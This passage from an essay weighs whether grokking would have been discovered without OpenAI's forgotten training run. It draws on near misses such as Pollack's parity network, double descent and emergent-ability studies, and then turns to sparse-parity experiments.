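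Chance also affects the length of the delay. Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 transformers on addition modulo 97 with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Each step used the entire training set, which was 30% of the addition table, and every network memorized it within 250 steps. Twenty-nine networks took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% held-out accuracy, and the thirtieth had not reached it when the experiment ended at 25,000. Three thousand steps before reaching that level, the 29 averaged only about 16%. Somebody who trained one network for 3,000 steps would have seen little sign of improvement, and even with 10,000 steps they would have needed some luck to see it reach 95%. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, points out that most reports of grokking describe single training runs, which hides this variation.

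The amount of training data and the optimizer settings have a more predictable effect. Kataria, in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, trained simple networks on modular arithmetic with 384 combinations of settings. According to the formula fitted to those runs, doubling the share of the table in the training set makes a network generalize in about a quarter of the time. Reducing weight decay tenfold multiplies the time to generalize by about 4.4, and reducing the learning rate tenfold multiplies it by about 3.2. Doubling the network's width shortens it by only about a sixth. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports the same exponents for data and width and appears to describe the same study. It cautions that transformers may behave differently.

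A formula like this probably understates the wait near the smallest workable training set. It implies that cutting the training set from 30% of the table to 25% makes the wait about 1.45 times as long. Power and colleagues found that the same cut made the wait five to eight times as long, although on a different task, which involved reorderings of five objects.

Kataria also found a sharp boundary between combinations of learning rate and weight decay that produce grokking and those that don't. Mehendale and Chopra saw something similar when they trained their simpler network with the standard loss. At a learning rate of 0.001, it generalized within 100,000 steps in one of five runs, and at 0.003 it did so in all five.

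### What an experiment needs

An experiment that could reveal grokking has to meet five conditions:

- *Repeated data.* Training typically goes over the same examples thousands of times.
- *A training set near the minimum size.* With too few examples the network never generalizes. With plenty, training and held-out accuracy rise together, as Nanda and colleagues also found.
- *Suitable optimizer settings.* The learning rate, weight decay and loss have to let training continue after the network has memorized its examples, and do it fast enough for the result to arrive before the run ends.
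- *Held-out testing.* Someone, or some program, has to keep measuring accuracy on unseen examples throughout the run.
- *No early stopping.* The run has to continue for many times as long as memorization took, even though held-out performance looks hopeless.

The delay also appears only when the network can easily memorize its training examples. That depends partly on the network's size, as Song and Ye showed, and partly on how the experimenter encodes the inputs. Prieto and colleagues normally represented each number as a row of 113 digits, all zeros except for a single 1. When they switched to random 14-digit binary codes, memorization became harder and the delay disappeared, even though the task was still modular addition.

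Most of these conditions, including repeated data, held-out testing and weight decay, were standard for anyone studying small networks in 2021. Small training sets were less common, except in studies of how much data a task needs, like the OpenAI team's. Some delay is also common on a suitable task. In Song and Ye's main comparison of sizes and primes, 13,407 of the 17,360 runs (77%) showed at least a short delay. A delay too long to dismiss requires a smaller training set or less helpful settings, which also make it more likely that the run ends before the network generalizes.

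On the other hand, such runs are short enough that a researcher could try many settings, even if most were wrong. At ten steps a second, the speed assumed earlier for the OpenAI team's network, Mehendale and Chopra's limit of 25,000 steps takes about 42 minutes. Trying every combination of five training-set sizes, four strengths of weight decay and three learning rates, with three random seeds for each, would take 180 runs, which one processor could finish in a little over five days. If the grid included settings like Mehendale and Chopra's, it would almost certainly contain several clear examples of grokking. But with ordinary early stopping, the same 180 runs would probably have finished much sooner and shown only overfitting.

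## Had anyone come close before, and what do near misses show?

Researchers had been training small networks on small datasets for more than thirty years before OpenAI's forgotten run. If some of them had nearly found grokking, that would be a reason to think somebody else would have found it soon.

Sociologists of science reason in much the same way. They call a discovery that several people make independently a *multiple*, and in 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, took such cases to suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post from the University of Turku, he had proposed two years earlier that "all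 scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing about his, so his not publishing delayed the results but didn't prevent them.

A list of multiples is a biased sample. It includes a discovery only if at least two people made it, and a discovery that everyone missed leaves nothing to record. The 150 cases therefore can't show what share of discoveries somebody else would have made. Publication biases the list in the other direction, because researchers who read about a result can no longer find it independently. Merton's "in principle" allows for that, but it also makes his hypothesis very hard to refute. Counting multiples also takes some judgment, since no two discoveries are identical.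 Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, mentions the sociologist Cozzens's suggestion that multiples may partly result from how scientists settle disputes over who was first.

The OpenAI team presented grokking at a workshop in May 2021, and from then on other researchers could learn of it. If nobody has discovered it independently since, that is only weak evidence about whether anyone would have done so without the presentation. Earlier work is better evidence, as are experiments that were already running when the news got out.

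### Accidents and good habits

Yaqub collected 118 examples of lucky discoveries, starting from Merton's private notes, and looked for what they had in common. Some began with an error, such as a spill or a forgotten dish. Others depended on a theory that made an observation look odd, on an observer with the right habits or instruments, or on colleagues who could make use of what someone had seen. Yaqub thinks each of these factors is necessary to some degree and none is likely to be enough alone. That fits the OpenAI case, where the accident mattered only because the team was already measuring the right thing and followed up on the result.

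One of Yaqub's cases is very similar. Barry Marshall, a junior doctor, spent months trying to grow the stomach bacteria that he and the pathologist Robin Warren suspected of causing disease. He expected them to grow within two days, so the laboratory threw out any plate that showed nothing after 48 hours. While he was away for Easter, someone left the plates in the incubator for five days, and he came back to a growing culture. The 48-hour rule had worked like early stopping. It was sensible given what people believed about the bacteria, but it prevented the laboratory from discovering that they needed longer to grow.

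Careful habits can keep a whole field from noticing an effect. Many scientists had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, but they always worked under the same lighting, so they missed that daylight greatly changes the result. Kelner and Dulbecco, who were less careful, found the effect because they sometimes left their plates near a window and sometimes didn't. When a good habit is the main obstacle to a discovery, several people may eventually make the discovery by being careless. Early stopping is such a habit, which is some reason to expect that a second forgotten training run would also have revealed grokking.

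### A jump without a wait

In the 1980s, physicists began applying the mathematics of magnets to neural networks, and around 1990 they found a sudden jump to perfect generalization. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes the simplest case, which Seung and colleagues worked out in 1992. It has a "teacher" network and a "student" network, each with *N* weights that can only be +1 or −1. Each network answers yes or no to an input, and the student trains on α*N* inputs that the teacher has already answered, so α is the number of examples per weight. If *R* is the overlap between the two sets of weights (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the student's error rate on new inputs is

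ε = (1/π) arccos *R*.

This is 50% at *R* = 0, which is blind guessing, and zero at *R* = 1.

The physicists assumed training is noisy, so the student wanders among possible settings of its weights and tends to end up with an error rate that is low but that many settings achieve. Vastly more settings produce a mediocre student than a perfect one, so with few examples the student usually ends up mediocre. More examples increase the penalty for each kind of error, and at a certain point the typical student goes directly from mediocre to perfect. Solving Kinzel's equations at that point gives an accuracy of about 70% just before the jump and 100% after it. For training without noise, *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) puts the jump at 1.245 examples per weight, or about 12,450 examples for a network with 10,000 weights.

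This jump started well above chance, and it came from adding examples. The physicists had deliberately removed training time from the problem. Kinzel explains that they could sum over all the states in which the student might end up, instead of following the weights from step to step. This made the problem solvable, but it also hid any delay. In the version with a lot of noise, the training error equals the error on new inputs, so the student never goes through a period when it has memorized its examples but fails on everything else.

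The theory still contained a hint of a delay. Just past the jump, the mediocre solution is *metastable*, meaning a student can stay stuck there for a long time even though the perfect solution is now better. Without noise, this happens between 1.245 and 1.5 examples per weight. Someone who simulated students in that range and plotted their accuracy against time might well have seen a plateau followed by a jump. But training accuracy would probably have jumped too, so this wouldn't have been grokking.

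*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a standard method that fits a linear model to data with weight decay, when the model has more parameters than the data require. Ridge regression has been in textbooks for decades, but the proof concerns a model that learns by small steps. Statisticians normally take a similar shortcut and calculate the final answer directly from a formula, so they had no training curve on which to notice the delay.

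### Pollack's parity network

An experiment from about 1990 came much closer. Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, trained a small network on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Pollack used only 13 of the 62 possible strings of up to five digits for training (Pollack, 1991, *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*). The network read one digit at a time and fed part of its output back in as a memory, so it could in principle handle strings of any length.

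Pollack saved the weights after every epoch and checked how each version responded to rows of ones: 1, 11, 111 and so on, up to 25 ones. The right answer alternates between odd and even as the row grows. From about epoch 60 to epoch 80, the network got better at telling short strings apart. At epoch 84 it still gave practically the same output for every long row, so it was right about half the time. At epoch 85, a small change in the weights made its output begin to alternate, and further training quickly widened the difference between the alternating outputs. By about epoch 200, it was correct on strings much longer than any it had trained on.

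Pollack saw that this was strange and called it "a new and very interesting form of mechanical induction". In *Language Induction by Phase Transition in Dynamical Recognizers*, a shorter account of the same experiment, he compared the change to a "flash of insight". He also noticed that the usual stopping rule could hide the change. Researchers at the time typically stopped training once every output was within 20% of its target, and a network could meet that standard on its training strings while failing on long ones.

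Pollack trained his network repeatedly on a very small set of strings and tested every saved version. Its performance on long strings rose from chance after it had learned to separate its training strings. But the delay was short. At most about 25 epochs passed between the first progress on short strings and the jump on long ones, and the network was still improving on short strings for most of that time. The test was also unusually hard, since most of the rows were longer than anything in the training set. The 49 short strings he had left out would have made a more ordinary held-out set, and the network might have got many of them right well before epoch 85.

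*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) returns to this task and reports that networks trained only on short strings sometimes learn to handle strings thousands of times longer. Somebody could have done similar work in the 1990s, and slower training or a different set of strings might have lengthened Pollack's 25 epochs into a delay too long to overlook. His papers were in print for about thirty years before OpenAI's forgotten run, so evidently a researcher can publish a near miss and recognize that it is strange without the full discovery following soon.

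### A wait without a jump

By the late 2010s, researchers had good reasons to keep training a network after it had learned its training set. Networks that processed many images per step tended to do slightly worse on new images than networks that processed fewer. In 2017, *Train longer, generalize better*, by Elad Hoffer, Itay Hubara and Daniel Soudry, reported that the difference largely disappeared when both took the same number of steps.

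The following year Soudry and other colleagues explained mathematically why a simple linear classifier keeps changing after it gets every training example right. Its boundary between two classes slowly moves toward the position that leaves the widest margin on both sides. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, such as from 1,000 to a million. They also showed that held-out loss can rise while the classifier improves. This gave researchers a reason to distrust a worsening loss curve well before anyone at OpenAI had to decide whether to stop a run. But the improvement they predicted is slow and smooth, and their results give no reason to expect that a network at chance will end up nearly perfect.

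*Deep Double Descent*, which Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues published in December 2019, described something more like a recovery. In some networks, the error on new examples falls, rises as the network overfits, and then falls again if training continues. Researchers call this *double descent* over training time. It was clearest when the team had deliberately mislabeled some of the training images. The networks were mostly image classifiers that performed well above chance even at their worst. Co-author Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, so at least some people there knew about a year before the forgotten run that overfitting can be temporary, but the team that found grokking still meant to stop its runs after a few hours.

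The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an earlier accident of the same kind in an April 2019 blog post, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. He once "accidentally left a model training during the winter break" and found in January that it was state of the art. He gave no task, curve or figures, so the model may have improved suddenly or gradually. A jump from chance is unlikely, though, because a model that ends up among the best in its field was probably doing reasonably well before the holiday. Karpathy's practical lesson was that networks keep improving for an "unintuitively long time", and he included it in a section on squeezing out the last bit of performance. The same post recommends early stopping as a remedy for overfitting.

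Karpathy's post is the oldest dated entry in the *'grokking (NN)' directory*, a long list of work on grokking on the writer Gwern's website. The directory also has a June 2021 paper by Lucas Beyer and colleagues, who trained small image classifiers to imitate larger ones for thousands of epochs. Accuracy rose slowly from a level that was already good. Neither entry describes grokking, and the directory lists no earlier sighting, though one may exist elsewhere.

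The most telling case came from a deliberate experiment. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) studied whether transformers can apply rules to new combinations of familiar parts. In one of their tests, COGS, a network must translate English sentences into logical formulas. Its creators had reported 35% accuracy on new kinds of sentences, using early stopping. Csordás and colleagues trained for a fixed 50,000 steps and reached 81% with their best settings. To understand the difference, they reran the original code with only early stopping turned off, and got 65%.

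The old stopping rule relied on a validation set of ordinary sentences, on which any reasonable network quickly scored close to 100%. That score then had no room to improve, so the rule ended training while accuracy on new kinds of sentences was still rising. On another test, which involves manipulating lists, training for about 237 epochs instead of 25 raised accuracy on longer problems from 50% to 65%. The team also saw double descent on this test, but only in the loss, while accuracy rose throughout.

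This wasn't grokking either, because average accuracy on COGS started well above chance and the networks could already handle new sentences of the familiar kinds. But some individual runs may have looked a lot like it. Changing one random seed in the original code left a network with 2.5% accuracy at the early stop. If that network would have recovered with more training, its accuracy on new kinds of sentences would have stayed flat and then risen steeply. Csordás and colleagues submitted the paper on May 17, 2021, ten days after the OpenAI team's workshop presentation, so they had almost certainly done most of the work without knowing about grokking. They found that early stopping was hiding late improvement because their scores disagreed with someone else's, which is common in research.

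Two other teams working on similar problems, in 2021 and 2022, stopped training when performance on familiar examples peaked. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), researchers trained transformers on tasks where the right answer depends on nested structure, such as one phrase inside another. Accuracy on a differently constructed test set kept rising long after accuracy on familiar examples had leveled off, and sometimes came close to perfect. This suggests that researchers who stop at the peak can vastly underestimate what a network will eventually learn. The earlier teams had also used networks with fewer or more layers than worked best, so training longer might not have been enough.

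### How likely was an independent discovery?

Physicists and Pollack had seen a jump without a long wait, while researchers in the late 2010s had seen gains after a long wait, but those gains weren't a jump from chance. Either group could have seen both together on small tasks with exact rules. An independent discovery was therefore plausible, but these near misses don't show how likely it was.

A simple model shows what a probability would depend on. Suppose researchers around the world do *r* relevant training runs a year, meaning runs of small networks on small algorithmic tasks. A share *q* of these have suitable settings and last long enough to show grokking, whether on purpose or by mistake. When a run does show it, there is a chance *s* that somebody recognizes it as strange and publishes it. Over *T* years the expected number of discoveries is *r* × *q* × *s* × *T*. If the runs are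 independent, the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − exp(−*rqsT*).

The table uses *r* = 200 and *s* = 0.5. These values and those of *q* are invented. The periods start in January 2022, when OpenAI's full paper came out.

| Share of runs that would show grokking (*q*) | Chance of discovery by the end of 2023 | Chance of discovery by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 22% |
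| 0.5% | 63% | 92% |

If one run in 200 were suitable, somebody would probably have found grokking within two years, but if only one in 2,000 were, it would probably still be undiscovered at the end of 2026. Nobody has measured *q*, and it is hard to judge by intuition whether a rare event happens once in 200 tries or once in 2,000.

Most long training runs shouldn't count toward *r*. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that, outside algorithmic tasks, researchers have produced grokking only by starting networks with greatly inflated weights, and that known studies without this trick report ordinary generalization. So few if any of the image classifiers that people accidentally left running would have grokked.

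The model also overstates the chance of discovery by treating runs as independent. A laboratory tends to use the same settings and stopping rule for everything, so suitable runs come in clusters. At *q* = 0.5%, the model gives an average of two suitable runs in two years. If they always come in pairs from the same laboratory, which either recognizes both or misses both, the chance of discovery falls from 63% to 39%. The invented value of *s* may also be too high. Yaqub mentions that many scientists had operated on an African frog before one of them, Zasloff, noticed the natural antibiotic in its skin. A late rise to 100% is harder to overlook, but it is easy to mistake for a bug.

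The years before the discovery provide some evidence about *q*, because a high value makes a long wait unlikely. With *r* and *s* as before, the chance that nobody finds grokking in three years is 22% if *q* is 0.5% and 86% if *q* is 0.05%. But the higher value also makes a discovery at any given moment ten times as likely, and OpenAI's team did eventually make one. Overall, three years of waiting followed by a discovery favors the higher value by between two and three to one. Ten years favors the lower value by about nine to one. The right number of years depends on when people began running enough experiments that could have shown grokking, which is no better known than *q*. Transformers date only from 2017, which suggests a short wait, but Pollack's network suggests that suitable experiments were possible by 1990.

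## Would testing large models for sudden jumps have found it?

People who test large language models could have found grokking only if their work had led some of them to train small networks on small algorithmic tasks. Most did not need to train a network, because they could compare existing models. The abilities they first noticed were in arithmetic.

### Sums by model size

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, came out in May 2020, probably a few months before the forgotten run. OpenAI had trained eight versions, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each on 2,000 random problems in each of ten kinds of arithmetic. When the prompt included some solved examples, the largest version got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and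 fewer than 10% of the three-digit ones.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-3 had simply memorized the sums. They searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found 17. There are about a million such sums, so at that rate the text contained several thousand, roughly as many examples as the grokking team later used for division. In effect, the GPT-3 team had a training set for addition and a much larger held-out set. But only 17 of the test problems were known to be in the training text, too few to compare accuracy on seen and unseen sums, and the arithmetic results covered only finished models. A model that had memorized those sums early and learned to add much later would have produced the same scores.

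In October 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* examined the same family of models in more detail. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as models got larger, but the paper also reported "phases of learning". When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models gave neither answer much probability. Mid-sized models favored George Washington for both, and only the larger models got both right. Here too, the phases were differences between models of different sizes.

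### When the jumps became a worry

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic treated these jumps as a safety problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They pointed out that developers can predict a large model's overall loss quite precisely but often can't predict what it will be able to do. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. In one of their examples, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. They warned that harmful abilities might appear just as abruptly.

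Threat-directed research starts from concerns like that warning. But the team took all three of its examples of abrupt jumps from earlier papers, and each example compared models of different sizes.

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from a large group of researchers, followed in June 2022. Its creators gave each test a score for "breakthroughness", which measures how much of a model family's improvement comes in one jump. Leaving aside its sign, the formula is

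(highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change from one model size to the next).

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example in which four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Breakthroughness is the range of the scores divided by the typical change from one model to the next, so here it is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5. If the scores rose steadily from 5% to 90% over the same four models, it would be only about 3.

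The formula works equally well on a series of snapshots from one training run. It would give a very high score to held-out accuracy that stayed near 1% for most of the snapshots and then rose to 100%. The BIG-bench researchers could have used it to detect grokking, but they applied it to models of different sizes.

Wei and colleagues published their collection of emergent abilities in the same month. One of their cases was Word in Context, a test in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that its design was at fault. Google later beat chance with a 540-billion-parameter model of much the same design. An evaluator who knew this history would have good reason not to give up on a failing task, but would wait for a larger model rather than train the same one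 for longer.

### Are the jumps in the models or in the scoring?

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford proposed that many of these jumps came from the way people scored the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model that improves smoothly at predicting each digit of an answer. If the test gives credit only when every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent, then a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets an answer of *L* digits right with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. For five digits, this gives:

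| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The first column rises in equal steps, but most of the improvement in the second comes at the end. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model that solves one problem in 5,000 has about a two-thirds chance of scoring zero on a test of 2,000 problems, which looks like a complete lack of ability.

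Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-bench occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

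The BIG-bench paper had already reported that partial credit made some jumps disappear. Wei and colleagues had also found that loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. But they thought the scoring method didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also appear on tests where the model only has to choose one answer.

Berti and colleagues later pointed out that a model which answers 2,724 when the sum is 9,724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting digits may give credit for something other than being able to add. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) dealt with the shortage of test data by sampling a very large number of answers from each model. This revealed steady improvement in small models that ordinary tests had missed, but some abilities still improved at an accelerating rate that the usual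 formulas couldn't fit.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It reports that copies of the same small network that differed only in their random seeds often split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. According to Berti and colleagues, the share that succeeds rises smoothly with size. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a company that trains a single model of each size has a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The jump between those two models would be real, but misleading about the effect of size.

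The argument over scoring was still unsettled in late 2026. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of several thousand public models that found no sharp threshold on any of twelve common tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in smooth measures during single training runs. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, considers the argument a distraction from what happens inside the networks. The evidence mostly supports a middle position, that Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the famous examples but not about sudden jumps in general. They had themselves said that large models might still have genuine emergent abilities.

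The dispute could have helped someone find grokking by making researchers look at training curves. Mostly it made them score finished models more carefully.

### Testing during training

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did test models repeatedly during training. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 language models from scratch and tested the three main ones after about every 43 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which gave roughly 70 snapshots for a run of 3 trillion. On the exam that Ganguli and colleagues had used, accuracy stayed near 25% until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The threshold was about the same for all three sizes, and it remained when the team scored the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

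These experiments had regular testing and long runs, but they couldn't have shown grokking on the corpus as a whole. Du and colleagues compare their curves to grokking and note that language models usually underfit their training text, meaning they haven't yet learned everything they could from it. A network has to fit its training set before there can be a delay between fitting it and generalizing. The team adds that a model might already fit some patterns in the text, such as addition, while underfitting the rest. To find a delay in one of those patterns, researchers would have to separate the examples the model had seen from those it hadn't, as the GPT-3 team did with its 17 sums, and do so for every snapshot.

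Baherwani and colleagues had an even finer record, with 154 snapshots from each of 50 training runs. To save time, they first checked whether the finished model could do a task, and searched the earlier snapshots only if it could. This is a sensible way to find out when an ability appeared, but it would record a run that ended during a long plateau as a failure, much as OpenAI's team recorded a failure for the polynomial that its networks never learned.

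AI companies have also promised to test models during training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods), even in the middle of a run. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests after every doubling. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase. All three companies have since revised these documents. Companies' system cards for new models mostly give results for the released model or a few snapshots of it, so outsiders rarely see how a dangerous ability developed over a whole run.

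Even the widely spaced tests would have been frequent enough to reveal grokking. For a network of fixed size, computation grows in proportion to the number of training steps, so someone who tested the famous division run at step 1,000 and after every fourfold increase in computation would have tested it again at 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and about a million steps. Held-out accuracy would have been near chance at the first few tests and close to perfect at the last. The obstacle is that the companies repeat their training data far fewer times. GPT-3's training run went over Wikipedia about three times and over most of its web text less than once, whereas the division run made about 110,000 passes over its equations.

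### From large models to small ones

The best reason to think that evaluators would have found grokking anyway is the cost of training large models. Nobody can train GPT-3 a hundred times to study one jump, so researchers have to produce jumps in small networks to experiment on them. Wei and colleagues suggested building an artificial task for this purpose. According to Berti and colleagues, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* did something similar, training 200 to 250 small transformers of each size on counting and addition.

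Evaluators also had a reason to choose arithmetic, since they had seen some of their clearest jumps there. The forgotten run reportedly began with the question of how many sums a model has to see before it can add, which is a natural question to ask after seeing GPT-3's results. Those results may well have prompted the question, since the run took place at the company that had just published them, although nobody on the team seems to have said so.

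*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows how useful grokking is for the concerns of an evaluator. Howe wants AI companies to have advance warning of a model's new abilities, and began by testing forecasting methods on 466 grokking runs. On one held-out set of runs, the best method typically gave a warning 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the delay.

But Howe already knew about grokking. A researcher who didn't might have studied a different jump, described in the second half of the same paper. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language in which some sequences repeat. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared suddenly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400 depending on the random seed, and Howe could forecast it about 975 steps ahead. This jump is repeatable, takes little compute, and doesn't require a network to memorize a small training set first, so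 a researcher looking for a small model of sudden jumps could have used it instead of grokking.

Even an evaluator who chose arithmetic would probably have set up the wrong experiment for finding grokking. Evaluators test ordinary decimal sums, which are too numerous to list. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models further on eight-digit addition, for which there are about 10<sup>16</sup> possible problems. A program can generate new problems at every step, so there is no reason to repeat any, and the model has little chance to memorize them. Using new problems is also better practice for finding out whether a model can learn to add. Training repeatedly on a few thousand fixed examples makes sense mainly for someone who wants to know how little data is enough, as OpenAI's team did.

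Evaluators also tended to vary the size of their small networks, as they had with large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct photographs and recognize handwritten characters, produced artificial jumps by changing the scoring, and plotted the results against the number of parameters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* varied size and random seed. This was reasonable because an evaluator usually wants to know what the next, larger model will be able to do. These experiments would reveal grokking only if somebody also tracked individual networks during training and used a small enough training set.

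Most of the studies described here came after OpenAI's team presented grokking in May 2021, so they can't count as failures to discover it. Only the two from 2020 are earlier. Ganguli and colleagues, writing about a month after the full grokking paper, mention grokking in a footnote as similar behavior during the training of a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite grokking.

Without the forgotten run, the paper by Ganguli and colleagues would have lacked a footnote about grokking but reported the same experiments. BIG-bench and the comparisons that Wei and colleagues made would probably have been the same too. None of these experiments could have shown grokking, so research motivated by sudden jumps in large models seems unlikely to have found it by the end of 2023, with perhaps a one in ten chance. By the end of 2026 the chance might be one in four, mainly because more researchers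 had begun to study jumps by training many small transformers.

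## Would research on phase transitions in training have found it?

Researchers who study phase transitions follow a single network as it trains, so their graphs have training time on the horizontal axis, as needed to see grokking. Most evaluators' graphs don't. The closest thing to a test of whether this research would have found grokking appeared in July 2022, six months after the full grokking paper. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) wanted to understand emergent capabilities such as those of GPT-3, so they looked for a very small problem on which networks also improve suddenly.

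### A puzzle with no partial credit

They chose a problem called *sparse parity*. Each example is a random string of *n* zeros and ones, and its label indicates whether *k* secret positions contain an odd number of ones. The secret positions are the same for every string. With 50 positions, 4 of them secret, the network has to learn from labeled strings which of 230,300 possible sets of positions determines the label.

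Knowing three of the four positions doesn't help, because the fourth bit changes the answer half the time, so predictions made without it are no better than a coin toss. A learner that can only try a set and see how well it predicts the labels can't do much better than going through the sets one by one, which takes on the order of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> attempts. Sparse parity needs very little data despite all this computation, since each labeled string rules out about half of the remaining sets, and 20 or so strings usually contain enough information to identify the right one.

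Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of *n* = 10, 20 or 30 bits with *k* = 2 to 4 secret positions. At a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the random starts reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as *n*<sup>*O*(*k*)</sup>, or *n* raised to some multiple of *k*, but faster than that on longer strings. Most of the networks stayed at about 50% accuracy for a long time and then improved rapidly. The team proved that one simplified network has an error rate above 49% for almost all of the time before it succeeds.

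The team showed that the training signal contains a faint hint from the start, because it pushes the weights on the secret positions slightly harder than the others. If the network were searching at random, a few lucky runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. In a simple case the hint is about *n*<sup>−(*k*−1)/2</sup>, which is roughly 1/350 for 50 bits and four secret positions. The noise from a single example is about 1, and averaging over *t* examples reduces it to 1/√*t*. So the hint stands out from the noise after about 50<sup>3</sup> = 125,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, or 3,900 steps at 32 strings per step. During those steps the weights on the secret positions pull ahead of the others while accuracy stays flat, much as the networks that learned modular addition built their rotation procedure before their test scores improved.

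None of these main experiments could have shown grokking, because they used streaming data. When every string is new, the network's accuracy on its next training batch is also its accuracy on unseen examples, so the two can't diverge. The paper lists the absence of overfitting as an advantage of this design. The team trained about 100 million networks, largely to check how reliably they learn and how training time grows. In the earlier simple model of discovery, no number of streaming runs increases the chance of finding grokking.

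### The runs that did show grokking

Barak and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments with repeated data. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on a fixed sample of strings, and varied the size of the sample and the strength of weight decay. With a large sample, training and held-out accuracy stayed close. With a very small one, the network never found the rule. With sample sizes in between, it memorized the sample, did badly on new strings for a long time, and then got them right. Stronger weight decay let the network generalize from fewer strings, but too much stopped it from learning at all.

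Changing from a stream to a fixed sample is a small step in practice. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used a similar network with 1,000 hidden units on 40-bit strings with three secret positions. They trained it on 1,000 fixed strings, far fewer than the *n*<sup>*k*</sup> estimate of 64,000, and held-out accuracy went from chance to perfect long after the network had memorized the training strings. By the end, six or eight of the hidden units were enough to reproduce the network's answers. Sparse parity has since become a standard example of grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) calls it the canonical grokking task outside modular arithmetic, and *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses it to test a method for shortening the delay.

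The parity experiments would have needed both a fixed training sample and weight decay to show grokking. Barak and colleagues mostly used a loss that falls to exactly zero once the network gets an example right by a fixed margin. A network that has memorized a fixed sample by that margin gets no further training signal, so without weight decay it would stop changing and never generalize. But weight decay is a common response to overfitting, so anyone who tried a fixed sample would have had an obvious reason to add it.

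Barak and colleagues already knew about grokking when they ran these experiments, so their small-sample runs are a replication on a new task. Their introduction cites Power and colleagues' result as an example of a sudden improvement, and they describe the small-sample runs as showing "the grokking phenomenon".

Even without the accidental discovery, researchers would have had a fairly strong reason to try training repeatedly on a small, fixed set of examples. If 20 strings contain the answer and a network uses 125,000, a researcher in learning theory will want to know whether repetition lets it manage with fewer. The paper criticizes streaming for tying training time to the number of examples, and its conclusion recommends varying the two separately. Varying the sample size also leads researchers to the narrow range where the delay in generalization is easy to see, as it did for OpenAI's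 team.

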